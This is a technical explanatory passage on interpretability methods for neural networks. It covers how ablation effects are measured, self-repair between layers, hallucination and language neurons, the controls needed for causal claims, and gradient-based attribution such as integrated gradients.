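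A change in probability can be a poor measure of how much a logit changed. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer that solves sudoku-style puzzles and examines neurons associated with "naked singles", cells that can hold only one digit. In 1,000 board positions with two such cells, setting the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill to their average values lowered the correct digit's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit for the other cell rose by only 0.66, so the neurons acted mainly on their own cell. Starting from a probability of 0.6, a drop of only 5 in the logit would also lower the probability by 0.59.

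The choice of measure can also change where an effect appears to be, so claims about where a model stores a fact may depend partly on it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patches the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, five at a time, while the model recalls facts. More of the effect appeared at the last token of the subject when it was measured by probability than by logit difference. The relative effect there was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference when the contrasting prompt had a different subject, and 1.74 and 0.77 when the contrast came from random noise.

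Changes in probability can also fail to reveal components that work against the correct answer. In a denoising experiment, the correct token often starts with a probability near zero, so a component that lowers its logit further can barely lower its probability, as in the top row of the table.

Logit difference has a different weakness, because it compares only two tokens. If removing a neuron lowers the logits of both "are" and "is" by 2, the difference stays the same even though "was" may now be the most likely word. One remedy is the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. This accounts for any change in which competitor is strongest after the ablation. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the margin when it ablates learned features in an image classifier.

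Rank, the target's position when all tokens are sorted by logit, depends on how close together the logits are. A token can drop hundreds of places by losing one logit in a crowded range, or stay in first place after losing four. Accuracy is even coarser, since it changes only when the model's top prediction becomes right or wrong. It shows whether an intervention matters in practice, but gains on some examples can cancel losses on others. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that, in an audio model, zeroing 26 neurons that responded to both classical music and jazz had a greater effect than zeroing random neurons, but also improved accuracy on country and pop, so a single accuracy figure for all genres would have hidden part of the effect.

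### Direct and total effects

Changing a neuron and rerunning all the later layers measures the neuron's total effect. To measure its direct effect, the researcher holds every later component at its value from the original run, so the change can reach the logits only through the residual stream. A neuron has a direct effect only at the position where the model is predicting the next token, because information from earlier positions must pass through attention.

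If a neuron adds 1.0 directly to the logit difference and a later neuron responds by adding another 0.5, the total effect is 1.5. If the later neuron instead subtracts 0.6, the total effect is 0.4. The total effect can be zero even when the direct effect is large.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model with 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated whole attention and feed-forward layers, one at a time, by substituting values from 15 other prompts. They averaged the results because single replacements were noisy. They measured the logit of the model's top token minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

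For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also removes its output from what later layers receive. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, which makes sense if their main role is to provide input to later layers.

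### When later layers compensate

The total effects were smaller because later layers changed their output after the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the correct token. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the top token's logit, but lower it less when an attention layer that supports the token is missing. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablation would make a layer that directly contributes 2 logits appear to contribute only 0.6.

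Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components by itself, which would reward robustness, but they did not test this.

A toy model from the same paper shows why a null result is ambiguous. A component has the value $x$, which normally equals the input $u$, and the output is

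$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

Suppose a researcher sets $x$ to zero and $y$ does not change. One explanation is erasure, where $f = -x$. The later stage removes whatever the component writes, so $y$ is zero before and after the intervention. Another is self-repair, where $f$ is zero when $x = u$ and equals $u$ for any other value of $x$, so $y$ equals $u$ before and after. In the self-repair case, ablation gives the component a score of zero even though it produces the entire output in normal use.

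Recent evidence suggests that something like erasure happens all the time in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's contribution pointed partly against that of the layer before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

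Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution up and down to see how the next layer responded. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer began to write in the missing direction, most strongly in early layers. They warn that such extreme changes create states that never occur in normal use, and that the compensation may come from a separate repair mechanism.

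They also found that the correction is selective. In simplified form, if a layer receives a small extra vector $\Delta$ and responds by adding $\lambda\Delta$, the residual stream then contains $(1 + \lambda)\Delta$. Among the main directions of the previous layer's output, many had $\lambda$ near −1, so the next layer cancelled them almost completely, while others had $\lambda$ near 0.5, so the next layer amplified them by about half. A neuron whose output vector lies in a cancelled direction could be very active and still have little total effect.

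Both studies intervened on whole layers, so neither shows how strongly a model compensates for the loss of one neuron. But they give reasons not to assume a neuron is idle just because removing it didn't change the prediction. To test for compensation, a researcher can check whether the direct contributions of later components shifted after the ablation, or remove the neuron together with a suspected backup. McGrath and colleagues note that compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation is still somewhat informative.

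### From single neurons to sets

Redundancy can hide a neuron's effect even if no later layer changes its behaviour. In the earlier example where either A or B was enough to signal a plural subject, ablating either neuron alone has no effect, but ablating both removes the plural verb. When the model needs both signals, ablating either neuron causes the full loss, so adding the two effects counts that loss twice. A backup component raises a similar problem because it may affect the prediction only after the component it backs up is removed. Mueller and colleagues note that the literature on causality calls this preemption.

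A complete account would therefore require testing sets of neurons. A group of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ sets, counting the empty one, so three neurons have 8. For the 352,256 feed-forward neurons of Llama-7B, the number of sets is about 106,000 digits long, and testing only the pairs would take 62 billion runs.

Researchers therefore test a small selection. They may add neurons to a set one at a time, choosing the most effective at each step, or ablate the top-scoring neurons together. Mueller and colleagues consider these methods useful approximations that don't solve the problem of dividing credit among neurons. A search that begins with single-neuron scores would never pick A or B in the redundant case, because each scores zero.

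Another approach is to ablate many random subsets and fit a formula that predicts the results. Shah and colleagues (2024), cited by Ferrando and colleagues, found that a linear formula with one weight per component predicted such effects well. A linear formula would give A and B some credit each, but it could not represent that the prediction fails only when both are missing.

### The cost of testing every neuron

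Even testing neurons one at a time takes a lot of computation. Testing every neuron in Llama-7B takes 352,256 forward passes for a single prompt, plus one for the original prediction. At 50 passes a second, that would take about two hours per prompt and 82 days for 1,000 prompts. Testing each token position separately in a 20-token prompt would multiply the work by 20. Storing the results of layers below the changed neuron saves about half of the computation on average, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Attribution patching avoids most of these passes by estimating the effects from gradients.

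Testing every neuron has the advantage of requiring no prior theory about which ones matter. Mueller and colleagues cite Vig and colleagues (2020) and Finlayson and colleagues (2021), who changed neurons one by one in language models and measured the probability of correct completions.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) worked at an even finer scale in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* By "neuron" they mean one number in a weight matrix, a single connection between units. They trained three image classifiers, LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and Mini-ImageNet (100 classes), which have 60,000 images each. They set every weight to zero, one at a time, and measured accuracy on held-out test images. They then ranked the weights by the accuracy lost and, separately, by absolute size.

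On CIFAR-10, just over 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other. Unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so large weights were more likely than others to matter, but size was a poor predictor of which weights mattered. This is relevant to pruning, where engineers often shrink a network by deleting its smallest weights.

The ranking by accuracy is unreliable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, and they report no estimates of variance. The test set also has only 6,000 images, so accuracy can take only 6,001 values, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Huge numbers of weights must therefore be tied, and their order is arbitrary. A continuous measure such as the margin would have separated many of them.

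Changing many weights together had easily detectable effects. Adding the same small amount to every weight in the largest tenth lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random tenth. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues set the largest tenth to zero and retrained the remaining weights for 20 rounds. Both ResNets stayed at roughly chance accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they recovered from losing any other tenth. Most of the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights.

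## Do neurons whose activity tracks a behaviour also cause it?

A neuron that fires strongly whenever a language model makes up an answer may push the model to do so, or it may only respond to unfamiliar names while other parts of the model produce the false answer. Researchers have studied neurons linked to hallucination, particular languages, network addresses and benchmark tasks, testing both whether the neurons' activity predicts the model's behaviour and whether intervening on the neurons changes it. The two kinds of test often give conflicting results.

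### Probing classifiers

Probing classifiers, or probes, predict a label such as "this answer is false" from a network's activations. Many are logistic regressions, which give each neuron's value $f_i$ a weight $\theta_i$ and convert the weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{false answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i \theta_i f_i)}}$$

An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about the label, but the model may never use it. With 348,160 neurons and only 2,000 examples, a probe has enough weights to fit almost any labels, so it should be judged only by its accuracy on new examples. Even that accuracy can mislead, because probes can score highly on control tasks with random labels, a finding by Hewitt and Liang that Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) cite in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*.

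### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used a probe to look for neurons that predict hallucination in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question from the TriviaQA dataset. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance. GPT-4o then marked the answer tokens, the words that carry the factual claim.

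Their probe reads a quantity called CETT, which they take from earlier work. For neuron $i$ at token $t$, it is the length of the vector that the neuron adds, divided by the length of the layer's whole output:

$$\text{CETT}_{i,t} = \frac{\lVert a_{i,t}\, v_i \rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_k a_{k,t}\, v_k \big\rVert}$$

Gao and colleagues interpret a neuron's CETT value as the fraction of the information flow that comes from that neuron. However, the values need not add up to one, because output vectors can cancel. In the earlier example of two neurons that cancel each other in one dimension, the layer's output $(0, 1)$ has length 1, but the neurons' CETT values are 5 and 5.1. CETT also leaves out the direction of a neuron's output, so a neuron that pushes towards the correct answer gets the same score as one that pushes equally hard against it. Gao and colleagues call CETT a measure of "causal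 efficacy", but computing it does not involve checking whether the prediction depends on the neuron.

Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens. They trained the probe to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses from everything else, which makes it less likely to select neurons that are active during any answer or throughout the text. An L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the probe's weights, set most of them to exactly zero. They named the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, these were about nine of the 458,752 neurons, or 0.02 per thousand.

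On new TriviaQA answers, half of them false, probes on H-Neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. Probes on the same number of random neurons were right 56% to 68% of the time. The H-Neuron probes also did better on biomedical questions, where they scored 66% to 76%. But on questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine, the H-Neuron probe for Llama-3.1-8B was right only 43% of the time, compared with 51% for random neurons.

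Gao and colleagues tested causation by multiplying the H-Neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. They measured how often each model accepted a false premise, adopted false information from a passage, abandoned a correct answer when challenged, or complied with a harmful request. All four behaviours generally became more common as the factor rose, though not steadily in every model. They conclude that H-Neurons drive "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one form of it.

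The paper uses random neurons as a control for detection but describes no such control for the scaling experiments. Tripling the activations of other neurons with large outputs during answers might also have made the models less careful. The experiments therefore show that changing the activations of the identified neurons can change compliance, but not that those neurons have a special role in it.

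### Do they work in other domains?

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether a probe trained on one kind of question works on another. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. For each model, they trained a separate probe on each domain and tested it on all six.

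AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average AUROC was 0.783 when probes were tested on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 when they were tested on another. Probes trained on general knowledge fell from 0.861 in that domain to between 0.510 and 0.634 in others. In one model, a probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, which means it tended to give correct answers higher scores than false ones.

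Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different neurons accompany hallucination in different domains, but their domains differ in task as well as subject. The finance task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task is to decide whether a program has a security flaw. A wrong label on either task is an error, but hardly a made-up fact. If a model answers "yes" too often on one task and "no" too often on another, a neuron that only tracks "yes" will predict errors on the first and correct answers on the second.

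The best transfer was between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects rely on structured logical reasoning, but both datasets are also multiple-choice tests. Gao and colleagues found good transfer from trivia to biomedicine when both tasks were answering factual questions. So the format of the task may matter more than the subject.

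The two studies also define CETT differently on paper. Vaddi and Vaddi write

$$\text{CETT}_i = a_i\,\lVert v_i \rVert$$

which has no denominator and keeps the activation's sign. If the rest of the layer doubles its output while neuron $i$ stays the same, the original CETT roughly halves, while this version does not change. A strongly negative activation counts as a large contribution in the original and as a very low value here. Vaddi and Vaddi say that they follow the original procedure, so the difference may lie only in the formula they printed, but it makes the two sets of results harder to compare.

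Vaddi and Vaddi also repeated the scaling experiment in three of the models, on 200 new questions per domain, this time with random neurons as a control. Setting the H-Neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.0019, or about two answers in a thousand, and tripling their activations changed it by less. Neither effect was statistically significant. This counts against the idea that silencing a few H-Neurons would make a model more truthful. It does not directly contradict the original result, because Gao and colleagues measured compliance rather than wrong answers.

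### How an L1 penalty chooses between similar neurons

The set of neurons that the probe selects is itself uncertain. Training minimises the probe's prediction error plus an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$, where $\theta_i$ is the weight on neuron $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose neurons A and B have identical values on every example, and the best fit requires their weights to add up to 2. The table compares the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which uses squared weights, for $\lambda = 1$.

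| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L2 penalty favours sharing the weight equally. The L1 penalty is the same for all three options, so a tiny difference between the neurons can determine which one is chosen. If A's values are 1% larger than B's, a weight of 1.98 on A has about the same effect as a weight of 2 on B, and the solution with the smallest penalty gives A all the weight and B none. A slightly different sample of questions could reverse the choice.

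B's zero weight therefore doesn't mean that B is unimportant. The two neurons can fire together but have different output vectors, and perhaps only B's vector affects the answer. An L1 probe would be equally accurate with either neuron.

Cavus and colleagues tested whether this problem affects H-Neurons. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B, using 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from web searches). Detection worked again, though unevenly. In Gemma 3 4B, AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. They then checked whether the chosen neurons were the only ones that could have done the job:

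- Of the 22 H-Neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected.
- When they resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the average overlap between the resulting sets was 0.45 to 0.69, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set.
- When they ranked neurons with an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the H-Neurons appeared in an equally long list of top neurons.

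Four H-Neurons were selected on both TriviaQA and BioASQ, compared with about 0.0002 expected by chance, so the selection is not arbitrary. NQ-Open and BioASQ had no H-Neurons in common, but the probe trained on NQ-Open still reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. More than one set of neurons must therefore carry information about false answers.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that detection holds, that H-Neurons have a causal effect as a group, and that these particular neurons do not uniquely encode hallucination. The evidence for the second claim is thin. They set the H-Neurons to zero and tested 500 questions with five random seeds:

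| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-Neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero | H-Neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.482 | 0.490 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.467 |

Silencing the H-Neurons significantly reduced accuracy in both models, but the significance test compared each altered model with the unchanged one, not with a model in which random neurons were silenced. In Gemma 3 4B, silencing the H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 1.4. In MedGemma 4B, silencing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the drop from silencing the H-Neurons.

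The direction of the effect is also puzzling. Silencing neurons that cause hallucination should make a model more accurate, but both silencing the H-Neurons and doubling their activity reduced accuracy. Perhaps the model refused more often when the H-Neurons were silenced, since the scoring counted refusals as wrong. General disruption to the model would explain both declines more simply. Cavus and colleagues did not check whether other abilities suffered, and they name this as the most important next test.

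### Language neurons

The same question applies to language-specific neurons. Tang and colleagues' entropy score, LAPE, selects neurons that fire mainly on text in one language. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) argue that a neuron should count as language-specific only if the model depends on it more for that language than for others.

CRANE first estimates how much each neuron contributed to the output on each text, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. It then looks for neurons whose relevance is concentrated in a few texts of one language. The measure of concentration is kurtosis:

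$$\text{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}$$

Here $R$ is the neuron's relevance across texts, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The fourth power makes kurtosis large when a few texts have extreme relevance values. CRANE selects neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others. High kurtosis is only a reason to test a neuron, and the evidence about its function comes from setting the selected neurons to zero.

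Le and Li did this in LLaMA2-7B for English, Vietnamese and Chinese, with one multiple-choice test per language. They compared CRANE with LAPE and with random neurons, using the same number of neurons each time. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, on the target language's test and on the other test where it fell most.

| Target language | CRANE: target, other | LAPE: target, other | Random: target, other |
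|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0, 9.1 | 0.0, 1.2 | 3.3, 2.9 |
| Vietnamese | 14.9, 10.6 | −1.1, 0.9 | 1.2, 2.0 |
| Chinese | 1.6, 3.8 | 0.6, none | 3.1, 2.0 |

Removing the neurons that CRANE selected for Vietnamese lowered accuracy on the Vietnamese test from 37.2% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing among four options. Removing the neurons that LAPE selected made almost no difference to any test. This supports Le and Li's argument that firing mainly on one language does not make a neuron necessary for it.

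CRANE's "language-specific" neurons also affected other languages. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered English performance by 10.6 points, and removing the Chinese set lowered performance in Vietnamese more than in Chinese. Le and Li use a score that is higher when removal causes a large loss in the target language and a small loss elsewhere. Random neurons scored higher than CRANE for Chinese (0.153 against 0.078) and higher than LAPE for all three languages, although Le and Li write that CRANE consistently beats both alternatives.

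The evidence is too weak to conclude that random neurons are better language neurons than LAPE's. The Vietnamese test has 900 questions, so changes of one or two points could easily be noise, and Le and Li report only one random result per target language. Multiple-choice tests may also miss what LAPE's neurons do, because a model can choose between A, B, C and D without writing any Vietnamese. These neurons could matter for producing Vietnamese text and still have no effect on the score.

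Le and Li also had GPT-4o grade free-form answers on a scale of 1 to 10. Removing CRANE's Chinese neurons lowered the average for Chinese from 2.4 to 1.5, while removing LAPE's raised it to 2.7. But the unaltered model's answers were already so poor that these scores are weak evidence. In the chat version of the model, removing CRANE's neurons lowered the average from 6.8 to 6.2, and removing LAPE's lowered it to 6.7.

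### Ranking the same neurons in two ways

The hallucination and language studies selected neurons with one measure and then intervened on them. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ranked the same units with both kinds of measure. They gave five models a short record containing a website's domain name and IP address (its numerical address on the internet) and asked for one of the two. Using ablation, they found between one and nine attention heads per model that matter for this task, then ranked the "neurons" inside those heads. By "neuron" they mean one output dimension of an attention head, not a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer.

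The correlational ranking uses information gain. Kadir and colleagues sorted each neuron's values into eight equally filled bins and measured how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about the prompt's type:

$$\text{IG} = H(Y) - \sum_{b=1}^{8} P(b)\,H(Y \mid b)$$

$Y$ is the prompt type, either a request for network information or an ordinary arithmetic question, and $H$ is entropy. If there are equally many prompts of each type, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If every bin contains 90% of one type and 10% of the other, the remaining entropy is 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits. For a neuron that separates the two types perfectly, the gain is 1 bit.

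The causal ranking uses zero ablation and the average fall in the log probability of the correct answer's first token.

The two rankings put the same neuron first in only one of the five models, Qwen3.5-4B. In three others, the top neurons were in the same attention head but at different dimensions, and in Qwen3.5-9B they were in different heads. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons carry overlapping copies of the same signal. The labels could also explain the mismatch, because the arithmetic prompts contain no record. A neuron that merely registers the presence of a record would therefore have a high information gain even if it played no part in copying the address.

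The comparison covers only the top neuron in each model. It also starts from heads that had already passed a causal test, so agreement is probably more likely than it would be across a whole network.

### Neurons that are usually active and neurons that respond

An experiment in *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) suggests that how researchers summarise activations matters as much as the activations themselves. The paper's method chooses training texts that strongly activate the same neurons as examples of the target task. To check that these neurons matter, the researchers switched off the 20 most prominent neurons in each layer of Qwen3-1.7B, 0.12% of the total. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 60.6% to 37.1%, while switching off random neurons lowered it by only 0.2 points.

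They then switched off just 28 neurons, about 0.006% of the total, chosen in three ways. (The heading of their results table has 25, but 28 matches their description.)

| Neurons switched off | Average accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60.6% | – |
| random | 60.5% | 0.1 |
| highest average score | 60.3% | 0.3 |
| largest difference between target and random texts | 42.8% | 17.8 |

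The neurons that were most active on average had little effect on accuracy. The loss of accuracy came from the neurons whose scores differed most between random texts and examples from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points, about 29% of its original value.

The score may partly explain the contrast. It is $|k_i \cdot x|$, the size of the neuron's value before the gate acts on it. In a gated layer, this can be large while the gate is nearly closed, so the neuron writes almost nothing. This could be true of the neurons with the highest average scores, but the researchers did not test it. The score was informative for larger groups. When the researchers divided each layer's neurons into groups of 50 by score and switched off one group at a time, the correlation between a group's average score and the change in the model's loss was 0.71.

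The 28 damaging neurons were found by comparing target texts with random texts, but the model needs them for many tasks, not just the target task. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 52.9% on HellaSwag and from 36.3% to 2.0% on TriviaQA. If the researchers had tested only HellaSwag, they might have reported that the neurons were specific to everyday reasoning.

### Which controls support a causal claim?

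After changing the neurons and observing the behaviour, researchers need to compare the result with the effect of changing other neurons in the same way. A significant difference from the unchanged model is not enough, because disturbing almost any part of a network has some effect.

Random neurons are a weak comparison because many of them contribute very little on a given text. A fairer control has the same number of neurons in the same layers, with contributions of similar size. The high-average set in the 28-neuron experiment comes closest, although it matches activity before the gate rather than contributions. Control sets should also be drawn many times, because a few neurons can do enormous damage and a single random set that includes one of them will give a misleading baseline.

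Showing that neurons cause a particular behaviour also requires testing other behaviours. If silencing "Vietnamese neurons" harms a model's English almost as much as its Vietnamese, those neurons support something more general. Increasing and decreasing the activations should usually push the behaviour in opposite directions. If both make performance worse, it is more likely that the changes damage the model than that the neurons control the behaviour.

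Testing a claim about individual neurons also requires comparing them with neurons that fire at the same time. Cavus and colleagues propose choosing control neurons from those most strongly correlated with the selected ones, but have not yet done so. If silencing the correlated neurons has the same effect as silencing the selected ones, the behaviour does not depend on the selected neurons in particular.

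### Detection without causation

A probe that detects false answers is useful even if its neurons have no influence on what the model writes. It also doesn't matter for detection that an L1 penalty picks one neuron from a group of similar ones, because any of them would work. Vaddi and Vaddi defend H-Neurons on these grounds, calling them reliable "diagnostic markers" after their own interventions had no effect.

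A detector does need a stable relationship between the neurons and the behaviour, and correlations can change when the data change. Kadir and colleagues tested their detectors, without retraining, on 500 internet address records from a different source and 500 trivia questions. Detectors that used whole attention heads kept an AUROC of at least 0.971 in all five models. Detectors that used only the top neuron in the causal ranking fell below 0.5 in three models, including one where the neuron had scored 1.000 on the original data.

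Choosing a neuron with causal evidence did not prevent this. In Qwen3.5-4B, ablation and information gain ranked the same neuron first, but its score still fell from 1.000 to 0.535. A neuron can help the model retrieve an address even if its values mean something different in other kinds of text, so a detector has to be tested on the kind of text it will monitor. In a small trial with more natural prompts, the whole-head detectors flagged all 25 cases that involved network information, but also 13 of the 25 that did not.

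## How does a gradient estimate a neuron's effect?

Ablating every neuron would take hundreds of thousands of forward passes. A gradient method needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, which runs from the output back through the earlier layers and takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Gradients are reliable only for small changes, and ablation often makes a large one, so researchers have developed several methods that try to reduce the resulting error.

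### The plain gradient

The gradient $\partial m/\partial a_i$ is the rate at which an output measure $m$, such as the logit difference, changes with neuron $i$'s activation $a_i$. If the gradient is 0.4, raising the activation by 0.01 raises $m$ by about 0.004.

One backward pass is enough for all neurons because of how a feed-forward layer writes its output. Raising $a_i$ by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta v_i$ to the residual stream, so the chain rule gives

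$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i} = v_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_{\text{next}}}$$

The backward pass computes the second factor once for each layer and token position. Multiplying it by each neuron's output vector gives all the slopes in that layer. The second factor includes every path through the later layers, so the gradient estimates a neuron's total effect, not just its direct effect.

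On its own, the gradient is a poor measure of importance. A ReLU neuron whose activation is already zero can have a large gradient, even though setting the activation to zero changes nothing. The gradient also depends on the neuron's scale, which is arbitrary. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights $k_i$ and halving its output vector $v_i$ leaves the model's function unchanged but halves the neuron's gradient.

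### Gradient times activation

To estimate the effect of zero ablation, treat $m$ as a function of $a_i$ alone. Taylor's theorem relates its value at zero to its value and slopes elsewhere:

$$m(0) = m(a_i) - a_i\, m'(a_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} a_i^2\, m''(c)$$

Here $c$ is some point between 0 and $a_i$. Dropping the last term and rearranging gives gradient times activation:

$$m(a_i) - m(0) \approx a_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

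This score doesn't depend on the activation's units, because halving the unit doubles the activation and halves the gradient, which leaves their product unchanged. The score is also correctly zero when the neuron's activation is zero. A negative score means the neuron lowers $m$, so removing it should raise $m$.

The estimate's error is the dropped term, which grows with the curvature $m''$ and the square of the distance between the activation and the baseline.

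### Attribution patching

The same derivation works for any replacement value $\tilde a_i$. Attribution patching takes this value from a contrasting input, as activation patching does, and multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations:

$$m(a_i) - m(\tilde a_i) \approx (a_i - \tilde a_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

The estimate needs two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass. Neel Nanda described the method in 2023 as activation patching at industrial scale. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula under an older name, input times gradient.

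The two baselines can give very different scores. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0 on "The parents" and 2 on "The parent". Its score on "The parents" is 0 with a zero baseline, but −2 times the slope if the baseline is its activation on "The parent".

A gradient taken on the original input estimates the effect of noising, which inserts the contrasting value into the original run. To estimate the effect of denoising, the researcher has to take the gradient on the contrasting input, where the slope may differ.

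### Where first-order estimates fail

The first problem is saturation, where the output has levelled off and barely responds to small changes. Suppose "are" and "is" have nearly all the probability, the logit for "are" is 5 higher than the logit for "is", and one neuron with an activation of 5 contributes that whole difference. The probability of "are" is 0.993, and its slope with respect to the logit difference is $p(1-p) = 0.0066$. Gradient times activation predicts that removing the neuron will lower the probability by 0.033. The probability actually falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.493, so the estimate is about 15 times too small.

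In this example, measuring the logit difference itself would avoid the error. But saturation can also occur before the softmax. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled the brightness of 30 random photographs from zero to full and recorded the output of GoogleNet, an image classifier. For most photographs, the score of the winning class levelled off once brightness reached about a fifth of its full level. The scores before the softmax and the activations in intermediate layers levelled off too.

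Sundararajan and colleagues also found that the pixels with the largest gradients could be irrelevant. The network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the high-gradient pixels were to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out these areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. They suggest that important features saturate once the network has learned them well, because the input is then far from the decision boundary.

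The second problem is curvature, including sudden changes of slope. Suppose a backup neuron switches on only when neuron $a$ falls below 2, so that the output is

$$y = a + \max(0,\, 2 - a)$$

If $a$ is 3, the backup is off and the slope is 1, so gradient times activation predicts that zeroing $a$ will lower $y$ by 3. But $y$ falls only from 3 to 2, because the backup compensates for most of the removed activation. The estimate can also be too small. If a later ReLU neuron is off but would switch on when $a$ was removed, the path through it contributes nothing to the gradient, however large its effect after the ablation.

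A poor baseline makes these errors worse. The neuron described earlier has an activation of 3.0 and a mean of 2.8, so zero ablation changes its activation 15 times as much as mean ablation does. With the same curvature, the error is 225 times as large. The larger change is also more likely to cross a point where some later neuron switches on or off.

### Integrated gradients

To deal with saturation, Sundararajan and colleagues averaged the slope over the whole distance from a baseline to the actual input. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, the integrated gradient of feature $i$ along a straight path is

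$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, all the features move together from their baseline values to their actual values. By the chain rule, the output $F$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

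$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i \text{IG}_i$$

The scores therefore add up to the full difference between the output and its baseline value, a property called completeness. Economists use the same calculation, Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, to divide a project's cost among its participants. The effects of separate ablations don't generally add up to the full difference, because features interact.

Computers approximate the integral by taking the gradient at $n$ evenly spaced points and averaging. If $n$ is 1 and the only point is the actual input, the result is just the gradient times the difference from the baseline. For the neuron that supplies the whole logit difference of 5, taking the gradient at the end of each step gives these estimates:

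| Steps | Estimated fall in probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.432 |
| 20 | 0.463 |
| exact | 0.493 |

Even 20 steps leave an error of 6%, because the slope changes quickly near the baseline.

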